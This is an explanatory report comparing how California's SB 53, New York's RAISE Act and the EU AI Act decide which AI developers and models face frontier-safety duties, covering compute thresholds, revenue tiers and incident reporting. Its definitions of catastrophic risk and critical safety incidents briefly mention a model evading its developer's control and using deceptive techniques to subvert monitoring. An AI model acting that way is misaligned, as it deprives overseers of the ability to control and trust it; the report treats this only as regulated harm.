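# Developer-Level and Model-Level Triggers in Frontier AI Legislation

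## The laws compared and the terms needed to compare them

Frontier AI laws regulate the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The principal examples are California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) and the chapter of the European Union's AI Act on general-purpose models. All three require companies to assess severe risks and explain how they address them. The laws differ in their *trigger*, the fact that makes a law's duties apply. The two American laws mainly use a developer-level trigger, which is a fact about a company, such as its revenue or its record of training large models. The EU's strictest duties have a model-level trigger, which is a fact about one model, such as the amount of computation used to train it.

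### How a frontier model is made and used

An AI model of this kind consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. In the first stage, pre-training, the developer breaks a huge body of text and other data into short pieces called tokens and has the model repeatedly predict the next token. After each batch, the training software adjusts the weights slightly to improve the predictions. The developer then makes the model usable through post-training, which includes training it further on examples of good answers (fine-tuning) and rewarding it for completing tasks successfully (reinforcement learning).

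The developer is not obliged to release the finished model immediately, or at all. *Internal use* means that staff use the model inside the company to write code, run experiments or produce data for the next model. The developer can release the model through a chat application or a paid programming interface while keeping the weights on its own servers, or it can publish the weights for anyone to download. After release, the developer does more post-training and issues updated versions. Retiring a model usually means withdrawing access to it, though the developer may keep the weights in storage. The developer cannot recall copies of weights it has published.

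The laws define particular points in a model's life. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, as *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), defines *deploying* a frontier model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving a third party access mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count, so a company can send an unreleased model to outside safety testers without deploying it. The AI Act's nearest equivalent is *placing on the market*, which means first making a model available on the EU market. SB 53's concept of risk is wider than its concept of deployment. It covers risk from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model, so a model that the company has not yet released, or has retired but kept, can still be a source of risk under the statute.

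### Training compute

Legislators on both sides of the Atlantic use training compute as a rough marker of how capable a model is likely to be. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP. SB 53 and the RAISE Act set the line for a *frontier model* ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. The usual estimate for pre-training is:

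training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six reflects the work that each token causes. To process one token, the model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes two operations. Working out how each parameter should change takes about four more. (Some models use only a part of their parameters for any given token, and for those the estimate takes only the active part.)

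Training a model with 300 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × (3 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than three times the EU threshold and a little over a third of the American one. If the developer then uses 7 × 10^25 FLOP for reinforcement learning, the total rises to 1.06 × 10^26 and the model becomes a frontier model in California and New York, even though the developer has done no further pre-training and may not have shown the model to anyone outside the company. The reinforcement learning counts toward the total because SB 53 includes compute from the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", and the RAISE Act uses the same words.

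There is no equally simple formula for reinforcement learning, because the compute it uses depends on how many attempts the model makes and how long each one runs. An outsider who knows a model's size and how much data it was trained on can therefore estimate the first figure in the example far more easily than the second.

### The three laws and a vetoed predecessor

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Its heaviest duties fall on *large frontier developers*, companies that have trained or begun to train a frontier model and whose revenues, with those of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding year. The law addresses catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute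 to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades the control of its developer or user. Companies send their reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The Attorney General enforces the law and can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to *California's SB 53*, a guide from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum.

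*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the bargain behind SB 53, in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and government bodies get the means to check their claims. California is already building on the law. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which regulate who may conduct AI audits but do not require developers to be audited (Mondaq, *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*). On 18 November the state published recommendations for further legislation, including ongoing oversight requirements for developers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

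New York has enacted the RAISE Act, but as of December 2026 it is not yet in effect. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version on 19 December 2025 and a rewritten one on 27 March 2026, with a start date of 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the first version imposed broad obligations on large-scale models "without adequate specificity". The rewrite adopted the definitions and much of the wording of California's law, and dropped a ban on deploying any frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

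DIGIT, a new office within New York's Department of Financial Services, will administer the Act. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the registration portal is open and that large frontier developers operating in the state must register by 1 January. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) describes the unit she set up in November to lead that work. Illinois has a comparable law, SB 315, which also starts in 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the Illinois law adds independent audits.

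The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024 as a general law on artificial intelligence, most of which concerns AI systems and their uses. Its chapter on general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), published two weeks earlier, help companies work out whether the chapter covers them. A *provider* is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under their own name. Every provider has some basic duties, with exceptions for certain open-source models. Stricter duties apply to providers of systemic-risk models, which are classed as such either because they meet the Act's criteria or by a Commission decision. The Commission enforces the chapter through its AI Office and, under the timetable in the Act as adopted, can fine providers from 2 August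 2026.

The United States came close to having a model-level law in 2024, when the California legislature passed SB 1047. The bill's duties attached to each "covered model", essentially one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Before beginning initial training of a covered model, a developer would have had to put in place a safety protocol, cybersecurity protections and the ability to shut the model down completely. The bill also required annual independent audits and incident reports within 72 hours. Penalties were tied to the model too. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, they could reach 10% of the cost of the computation for a first violation and 30% for later ones. Newsom vetoed the bill and asked for rules "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". An expert group then produced the report that SB 53 draws on.

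### Three questions about any duty

It is easy to confuse three questions when comparing these laws: what triggers the law, whether the duty concerns a company's conduct or one particular model, and when the duty must be met. The answers can vary independently, as four duties from the American texts show.

| Duty | What brings it into play | What it concerns | When it is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a frontier AI framework (SB 53) | The company is a large frontier developer | The company's conduct across its frontier models | At all times, with a review at least once a year |
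| Publish a transparency report (SB 53) | The company is a frontier developer | One model | Before or at deployment of a new or substantially modified model |
| Report a critical safety incident (RAISE Act) | The company is a frontier developer | An event involving one or more of its models | Within 72 hours |
| Put a safety protocol and shutdown capability in place (SB 1047, vetoed) | The model is a covered model | One model | Before initial training |

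The *frontier AI framework* in the first row is the document in which a large frontier developer sets out how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The *transparency report* describes a particular model, including its intended uses and any general restrictions on them. Both duties come from the same statute and apply to a company because of its own characteristics, but only the transparency report duty depends on a model's release.

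Overlooking the third question produces descriptions that are partly true but misleading. The Future of Privacy Forum writes that SB 53 "focuses on deployment-stage obligations". That is a fair contrast with SB 1047, which would have regulated companies before training started. But it is wrong about when the framework duty applies, because a large frontier developer must maintain and follow its framework even in a year when it releases nothing.

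Duties in these laws fall due in three main ways. A *continuous duty* applies whether or not the company releases anything, either at all times or at fixed intervals. One example is the disclosure statement in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. A large frontier developer must keep a current statement of its identity, addresses, owners and contacts on file with the new office. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model transfers or the information changes materially.

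A *release-time duty* arises when a developer releases or substantially changes a model. The standard example is the transparency report, which the developer must publish before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. A company that trains a frontier model but never lets a third party use it does not have to publish a transparency report for that model.

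An *incident duty* falls due because a specified harmful or dangerous event has occurred. Both American laws require frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident", and they define the term identically. It covers:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
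- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

California gives companies 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York gives them 72 hours, which can start as soon as they know enough to support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

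The duties that SB 1047 would have imposed before training do not fit any of these descriptions neatly, because they would have been due when a company was about to start a training run. The closest provision in the RAISE Act bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. This makes a continuous duty a condition for development as well.

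A law's trigger might seem to determine when its duties apply. A developer-level trigger singles out companies, which exist from one year to the next, so it would seem to call for continuous duties. A model-level trigger singles out models, which reach the public on a particular day, so it would seem to call for checks at release.

The assumption fails as a strict rule because SB 53 requires a transparency report from companies based on their status, but makes it due when they deploy a model. A weaker version, that most of the duties or the most demanding ones follow the expected pattern, could still hold. It is harder to test than the labels make it seem, because the American trigger depends partly on a model. Even a company with $100 billion in revenue is not a frontier developer if it has never begun to train a model using more than 10^26 operations.

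## When a company becomes a large frontier developer

California and New York use the same hybrid test to decide which companies are large frontier developers. A company must have trained or begun to train a frontier model, and it must have had enough revenue in the previous year. A company with a frontier model but not enough revenue has only the lighter duties.

### The model requirement

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) sets out SB 53's definitions, which build on one another and are almost identical to New York's. The first, *foundation model*, means a model that learned from broad data, that its developer designed to produce general rather than specialised output, and that people can adapt to many different tasks. A model needs all three features, so one built only to forecast the weather would presumably not qualify, however much compute went into it.

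A foundation model is a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations. That total includes any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as the law firm Cooley warns developers in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). A company that counts only its pre-training runs could therefore become a frontier developer without noticing.

A frontier developer is a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of," such a model and who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to exceed the threshold. Because intention is enough, a company that plans a run of 2 × 10^26 operations becomes a frontier developer on the first day of training. Its status is less clear if it abandons the run at 4 × 10^25 operations. It started the training, but it has not used enough compute and no longer intends to. The wording suggests that it then stops being a frontier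 developer, though neither law has a rule for abandoned runs.

It is also unclear how the law treats a company that modifies someone else's model. An article in Lawfare, a legal publication, gives the example of Airbnb, which makes extensive use of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. If the compute used to train the original model counts towards the total of a company that fine-tunes it, Airbnb might technically become a frontier developer by adapting Qwen for customer service, provided the original training and the fine-tuning together exceed 10^26 operations. If the original compute does not count, companies such as Cursor, which makes coding software, and Harvey, which makes tools for lawyers, could fine-tune openly available models and deploy near-frontier systems without falling under the law.

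The text partly supports both readings. It includes "the original training run" in a model's total, but it defines the developer by the compute that "the person has used". The second phrase seems to favour Airbnb, since Alibaba supplied nearly all of the compute. Courts have no clearer rule to apply, and Lawfare recommends a compromise in which the total is cumulative but the definition of frontier developer is narrower.

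New York's version, published by the New York State Senate, also defines "person" to include individuals, companies, other nongovernmental organisations and any "group of persons acting in concert", so two firms that train a model together could count as one developer. SB 53's own list of definitions doesn't include the term. New York also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models, and its Act applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. California has no academic exemption and no express territorial limit, although Cooley notes that California courts generally presume that state laws do not apply outside the state.

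### The revenue requirement

A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. An affiliate is any person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under common control with it, directly or through intermediaries. Neither law sets a percentage of ownership that amounts to control. An investor with a large minority stake but no power over the company's decisions would probably not be an affiliate, so its revenue would not count.

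The definition has no exception for revenue unrelated to AI or earned in other states. Money from investors is not revenue, so a start-up could raise $5 billion, spend all of it on training and remain in the lower tier, which is one reason to doubt that revenue is a good test.

A company can meet the model requirement on any day of the year, but the revenue requirement uses the previous year's revenue, so growth in sales can change a company's status only on 1 January. A retailer that had $5 billion in revenue last year and starts a qualifying training run on 10 May becomes a large frontier developer that day. A start-up that already has a frontier model and whose sales pass $500 million on 10 May does not become one until 1 January.

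### What each status brings

Large frontier developers have all the duties of other frontier developers and several more.

| Provision | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Basic transparency report at deployment | All frontier developers | All frontier developers |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | All frontier developers |
| Ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | All frontier developers |
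| Ban on retaliation against safety staff who report dangers | All frontier developers | None |
| Frontier AI framework, with yearly review | Large only | Large only |
| Summaries of risk assessments in the transparency report | Large only | Large only |
| Regular summaries to the state of risks from internal use | Large only | Large only |
| Anonymous internal channel for staff concerns | Large only | None |
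| Disclosure statement and a share of the regulator's costs | None | Large only |
| Civil penalties sought by the Attorney General | Large only | Large only |

A smaller frontier developer that publishes no transparency report, or hides a critical safety incident, breaks the law in both states, but neither state's Attorney General can seek the statutory penalty from it. In California, its employees can still sue over retaliation and recover their legal fees.

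Most of a large frontier developer's duties do not cover every model it builds. Its framework must apply to its "frontier models", and it must publish a transparency report only when it deploys one. If the company trains a smaller model with 5 × 10^25 operations, neither law requires its framework to cover that model, although the EU would presume that the model poses systemic risk. SB 53 encourages but does not require companies to report critical safety incidents involving smaller foundation models.

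California's whistleblower rules are an exception because the Labor Code gives them their own definition of catastrophic risk, which refers to foundation models of any size. A safety employee at a frontier developer is therefore legally protected when reporting a grave danger from one of its smaller models, even though SB 53 did not require the company to assess that model.

### Entering and leaving the upper tier

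Suppose a start-up trains a frontier model in 2026 and has revenue of $80 million that year, $600 million in 2027, and $400 million in 2028. Its status changes as follows.

| Year | Revenue that counts | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $80 million, from 2026 | Frontier developer |
| 2028 | $600 million, from 2027 | Large frontier developer |
| 2029 | $400 million, from 2028 | Frontier developer |

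These results follow from the words "preceding calendar year". The start-up stays in the lower tier throughout 2027, even if it has earned $500 million by October. If it deploys a new frontier model that November, it has to publish the basic transparency report but not the summaries of its risk assessments.

The company becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2028, and neither law provides a grace period. It appears to need a published framework that same day, covering the model it already has. It does not have to expand the transparency report it published in November, because that duty arises only when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. A company with $600 million in revenue will have expected the change, but one that finishes the year close to $500 million may not know whether it has crossed the threshold until its accountants close the books, some weeks after the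 framework duty has begun.

In 2029, because its revenue has fallen, the company no longer has to maintain a framework or send the states summaries of internal risks, although it may be running the same model for the same customers. The laws set no minimum period in the upper tier, so a company with revenue near the threshold could enter and leave that tier every year.

A laboratory with $10 million in revenue that belongs to a group with $50 billion becomes a large frontier developer as soon as it starts a qualifying run, because the group's revenue counts. The text is less explicit about whether the parent has duties too. A parent that did none of the training does not obviously meet the definition of a frontier developer, so the duties would seem to belong to the laboratory alone. New York's phrase about persons acting in concert might cover the parent if it took part in the training.

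Takeovers are harder to classify because the definition counts the revenue a developer "together with its affiliates" had in the preceding calendar year but does not specify when to identify the affiliates. Suppose a company with $10 billion in annual revenue buys the start-up on 1 July 2027. If the start-up's current affiliates count, the buyer's 2026 revenue is included and the start-up becomes large that day. If only companies that were already affiliates in 2026 count, the start-up stays in the lower tier until January. The first reading seems more natural, because the definition of an affiliate describes a present relationship. It also prevents a start-up from keeping lighter duties for up to a year after joining a very large company.

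The buyer might instead purchase only the model's weights. New York's law partly accounts for such sales by requiring a large frontier developer to renew its disclosure statement whenever ownership of the frontier model transfers. But a company becomes a frontier developer by training a frontier model or starting to train one, and the buyer has done neither. Read literally, both laws would allow a company to buy a finished frontier model and offer it to the public without becoming a frontier developer. If the company then fine-tuned the model, its status would depend on the unresolved question in the Airbnb example.

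A company that stops training frontier models seems to remain a frontier developer indefinitely. The phrase "has trained" has no time limit, so a company that trained one frontier model in 2025 and none since still qualifies, and it counts as large in any year that follows one with enough revenue. This makes sense while the company still runs or stores the model, which can still be a source of catastrophic risk, but less sense if it has deleted every copy. It would then have to maintain a framework that applied to no models, and neither law provides an exemption.

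New York's new office can adopt rules to implement the Act and could use them to settle some of these cases. California gave the agency that administers SB 53 no comparable general power. Unless the legislature clarifies the text, the courts will probably settle such cases there, in suits that the Attorney General brings.

### How the two states arrived at the same test

The version of SB 53 before the California Assembly in early July 2025 applied to any "large developer", regardless of revenue, meaning anyone who had trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, pointed out that such companies were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

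*SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 16 July, gives the reason for adding a revenue requirement. The committee cited the expert group that Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047. The group had concluded that compute thresholds may work best as "an initial filter to cheaply screen for entities that may warrant greater scrutiny". Wiener agreed to also require annual revenue above $100 million, to spare smaller start-ups. Anthropic had mentioned the same figure in a transparency proposal earlier that month.

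The July bill was also closer to a pure developer-level trigger. Once a company had trained one model above the threshold, the bill required it to publish a transparency report for each new foundation model it deployed, regardless of size. Its safety protocol also had to cover its smaller models, except any it excluded because they posed no material catastrophic risk, and it had to explain those exclusions.

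Amendments on 5 September narrowed this. The committee's next analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025) and written for a hearing on 11 September, lists the changes. The legislature raised the revenue threshold to $500 million, removed foundation models below the compute threshold and created the present two tiers. These changes removed most of the duties that a company with a frontier model and $300 million in revenue would have had under the July amendments. They also added some duties for such a company with $80 million in revenue, which the July amendments would have left out of the law.

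Three business groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, still objected. They wanted the bill to "focus on model risk, not developer size". They also wanted it to state that a developer's obligations do not extend to models that unaffiliated companies have substantially modified. The enacted law kept the revenue test and contains no such statement.

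New York first used training costs to define large developers. According to Cooley, the version that Hochul signed in December 2025 defined a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in compute. It also included models made from a frontier model by knowledge distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. A "large developer" was a company that had spent more than $5 million on a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total. The $5 million threshold could have mattered only for distilled models, because every other frontier model cost more than $100 million by definition.

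MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes how California's test replaced New York's original one. Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill unless lawmakers replaced its entire text with California's. She and the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, then agreed to use California's definitions but keep some of New York's stricter provisions, including the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The legislature wrote this compromise into amendments, which Hochul signed in March 2026. The new definition excludes distilled models unless their own training exceeds 10^26 operations.

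The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, concludes that the change narrows the group of large developers. It does move a company that has spent $150 million on compute but has little revenue from the full set of duties to the lower tier. But removing the cost requirement can also bring companies in. Once compute costs less than a dollar per 10^18 operations, a model trained with just over 10^26 operations costs less than $100 million. The original Act would not have applied to such a model, but the amended Act applies regardless of cost.

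### Which companies qualify, and who can change the test

California has no register of large frontier developers. The best evidence of which companies qualify is Anthropic's letter supporting SB 53, included in the committee's September analysis. Anthropic describes the bill as governing systems built by "frontier AI developers like Anthropic" and names Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as other frontier labs. All four have revenue well above the threshold, counting parent company Alphabet's revenue for Google DeepMind.

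The letter is weaker evidence about compute. Anthropic knows about its own models, but the letter gives no training figures for any company and uses "frontier labs" in the ordinary sense of companies at the leading edge. Its list of labs is also incomplete, since it omits Meta and xAI, which also train very large general-purpose models. The committee's examples of frontier models include R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, alongside models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but the committee does not claim that any of them took more than 10^26 operations to train.

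New York will provide better evidence in 2027, because its office must publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements. The list will show which companies accept that they qualify, but not whether any others should have filed. After a hearing, the office can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file.

California's Department of Technology must review the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer every year. It has to consider whether a company can tell in advance that the law will apply to it, how complicated the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The present test is hard for outsiders to verify, since companies seldom publish their training compute and private companies need not publish their revenue. The Department can recommend a different kind of test, including one based on what models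 can do, but only the legislature can adopt it. Before the September amendments, the bill would have let the Attorney General change the definition of a large developer by regulation.

The first review is due by 1 January 2027. The California Department of Technology invited comments until 1 June 2026, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. As of August 2026, the state's register of agency reports showed no filing under *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

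A separate group of experts made the recommendations that Newsom released in November. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) summarizes them as including baseline standards for "all AI companies", which could mean dropping the size requirement for those standards. The summary mentions no specific change to the revenue or compute thresholds. Even if California changes its definitions, New York's will stay the same until the New York legislature changes them. New York's office will begin recommending updates to the Act in 2028.

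## When a model comes under the EU's systemic-risk duties

A company's revenue does not affect whether it has systemic-risk duties in the EU. The start-up in the earlier example, which had a frontier model and $80 million in revenue, has only the lighter duties in California and New York. If it offers that model in the EU, it has the same systemic-risk duties as Google. A company with $50 billion in revenue would ordinarily have none of those duties if its largest model took 5 × 10^24 operations to train.

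A company's size affects how it complies and what it may have to pay. The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to help demonstrate compliance, lets smaller firms comply in simpler ways. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

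### What makes a model general-purpose

The strictest duties apply only to general-purpose models. The Act defines these as models that display "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different systems or applications. The definition excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market.

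The definition contains no numbers, so the European Commission supplies some in its guidelines. It generally treats a model as general-purpose if the model was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language or turn text into images or video. This compute threshold is roughly the amount needed to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large amount of data, and is a hundredth of the systemic-risk threshold.

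Meeting the criterion only indicates that a model is general-purpose. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP to transcribe speech meets it, because it produces text, but is not general-purpose if it can do nothing else. A model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP is still general-purpose if it can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and chose it partly because small companies can check it easily. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they do not bind companies and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

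### High-impact capabilities and the compute presumption

Under *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act (European Commission online copy, as it stood on 27 July 2026), a general-purpose model becomes a systemic-risk model if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them.

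The Commission expects the capability standard to rise as the best models improve, but the compute threshold stays the same until someone amends it. If the best models one day take 10^27 FLOP to train, a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 may be far less capable. The Act will still presume that it matches them, and its provider will have to prove otherwise.

A model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP that matches the most capable models has high-impact capabilities, so on a plain reading it is a systemic-risk model without any decision by the Commission. The notification rule also seems to cover it, because that rule applies to any model with such capabilities. Under the guidelines, however, only compute currently triggers notification. In practice, such a model would probably escape the duties until the Commission designated it.

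### Notifying the Commission

Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the requirement or it becomes known that the model will. Companies allocate compute well before they use it, so under the guidelines, providers should estimate the total before starting the large pre-training run. The provider of the 300-billion-parameter model in the earlier example can work out from its plans that training will take 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. It then has two weeks to notify the Commission, possibly months before the model exists.

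This duty most resembles those that SB 1047 would have imposed before training, although it requires only providing information. It is not continuous, and it is not tied to a release or an incident. It also shows that a law can attach duties to a model before the model reaches the public.

A provider whose estimate falls below the threshold must keep track of the model's total training compute for as long as the model is in use. If the provider uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training and adds 3 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning two years later, the model crosses the threshold at that point and the provider has to notify the Commission.

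The notification must give the compute to two significant figures and explain how the provider estimated it. A provider can multiply the number of chips by the seconds of use, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve, instead of using the formula based on parameters and tokens. For example, 10,000 chips that each have a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second and run for 60 days at 40% of that speed perform about 2.1 × 10^25 operations.

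The European Commission accepts estimates that are, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30%. A provider could therefore honestly estimate 8 × 10^24 for a model whose true figure is 1.04 × 10^25, slightly above the threshold.

### Contesting the classification

A provider can argue in its notification that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The most direct argument is that the model doesn't match the capabilities of the most advanced models. The provider has to supply the evidence, such as benchmark results or, for an unfinished model, forecasts of them. The Commission will also consider how far the model exceeds the threshold, so a provider at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP should have an easier case than one at 9 × 10^25.

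A provider cannot avoid classification by showing that its safeguards make the model refuse dangerous requests, because the European Commission considers that such a model still poses systemic risks, which the provider must continuously assess and reduce. The provider can count the same safeguards towards its duty to reduce those risks.

The duties apply while the Commission considers the provider's arguments. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must then notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision and hear its response.

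A provider that does not contest the classification at the start may find it hard to do so later. Suppose a model matches the best available models when its provider notifies the Commission, but is far behind the best models four years later. The definition of high-impact capabilities suggests that the model should no longer qualify, but Article 52 has no express procedure for removing the classification, because the right to request reassessment covers only models that the Commission has designated.

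### Designation by the Commission

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office. The criteria, listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XIII*, include the model's parameters, training data, compute, types of input and output, and results on capability tests. They also include its number of registered end-users and its impact on the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU have access to the model.

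These two criteria are the closest the Act comes to a test of company size, since a large company can usually find 10,000 business customers more easily than a small one. But they are based on one model's users, not the company's revenue, so a start-up with a popular coding model could pass 10,000 business users while earning little.

Passing that number doesn't by itself classify the model as one with systemic risk. If a model took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train and has 15,000 business users in the EU, the Act presumes that its market impact is high. But its provider has no systemic-risk duties unless the Commission considers the criteria and decides to designate the model.

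The Commission can also designate a model whose provider should have notified it but did not. The duties then date back to when the model met the requirement, and the Commission can fine the provider for failing to notify it.

| How the model qualifies | When the duties begin | How the provider can contest it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute above 10^25 FLOP | When the model meets the requirement | Arguments submitted with the notification |
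| Designation under Annex XIII | When the Commission informs the provider | Request for reassessment after six months |
| Designation after a missed notification | When the model met the requirement | No procedure in Article 52 |

A request for reassessment must contain objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider has to wait another six months before asking again.

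The Commission must publish and update a list of systemic-risk models, while protecting trade secrets. New York's list will name companies instead. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026. Some concerned safety, security and external evaluations, and those requests reportedly went to developers of some of the most advanced models. The Commission has not published the recipients' names.

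### Changing the threshold

The Commission can change the compute threshold, add benchmarks or revise the Annex XIII criteria through a *delegated act*, a rule it adopts under powers granted by the original legislation. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. California leaves such changes to its legislature.

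The Commission has considered using this power. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note, seen by the news service MLex, that listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and work on the systemic-risk criteria as a lower priority. The threshold was still 10^25 FLOP in the text of 27 July 2026.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect that day, did not change the test (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). It postpones the rules for high-risk AI systems and extends some relief to more medium-sized companies, but leaves Articles 51 and 52 and Annex XIII unchanged. Its one amendment to the articles on general-purpose models removes the Commission's power to give a code of practice general validity across the EU.

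The Commission has issued further guidance since July 2025, including answers to frequently asked questions that explain how the systemic-risk classification relates to the compute thresholds. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* summarizes these answers. It is unclear whether the Commission has replaced the guidelines themselves. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* gives 18 July 2026 as the publication date of guidelines on the scope of general-purpose AI, exactly a year after the date on the Commission's document, but the later date may be a mistake.

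### When an updated model is still the same model

Developers often update their models, so a law with a model-level trigger needs a rule for when an update becomes a new model. The Act has no such rule, but the European Commission's guidelines do. Under the guidelines, a model's life begins at the start of its large pre-training run, the main run that builds its general capabilities. Any further development by the provider, before or after release, counts as part of the same model.

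If the original model is a systemic-risk model, so are the provider's later versions of it, however little compute each update takes. The provider must assess and reduce the risks throughout the model's life, both before and after release.

The rule also affects deadlines. Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the guidelines apply that deadline to such a model's entire lifecycle. A version released in 2026 therefore appears to keep the 2027 deadline if the provider built it from one of these models. A model from a new pre-training run has no such grace period, which gives companies a reason to present a release as an update.

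The guidelines set no limit on how much a provider can change a model before it becomes a new one. On a literal reading, if a provider kept training the same weights for five years and used several times the original compute, the result would still be the same model.

### Models that other companies modify

A different rule applies when another company modifies the model. The European Commission treats that company as the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

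For a model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, the fine-tuning threshold is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. A company that fine-tunes the model with 10^24 FLOP does not change the original provider's responsibilities. A company that uses 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP becomes the provider of a systemic-risk model and must notify the Commission. Its basic duties, such as technical documentation, cover only the modification, but it must meet all the systemic-risk duties.

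Airbnb's position is much clearer in the EU than in California. Adapting Qwen for customer service would presumably take far less than a third of the original training compute, so Airbnb would not become a provider. The Commission says few modifications currently reach the threshold, but it expects more to do so as companies use more compute for them.

If a company doesn't know and can't estimate how much compute the original model took, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model. In the example above, a company that used 5 × 10^24 FLOP would be over this substitute threshold but well under the true one, so it has a good reason to ask the original provider for the figure.

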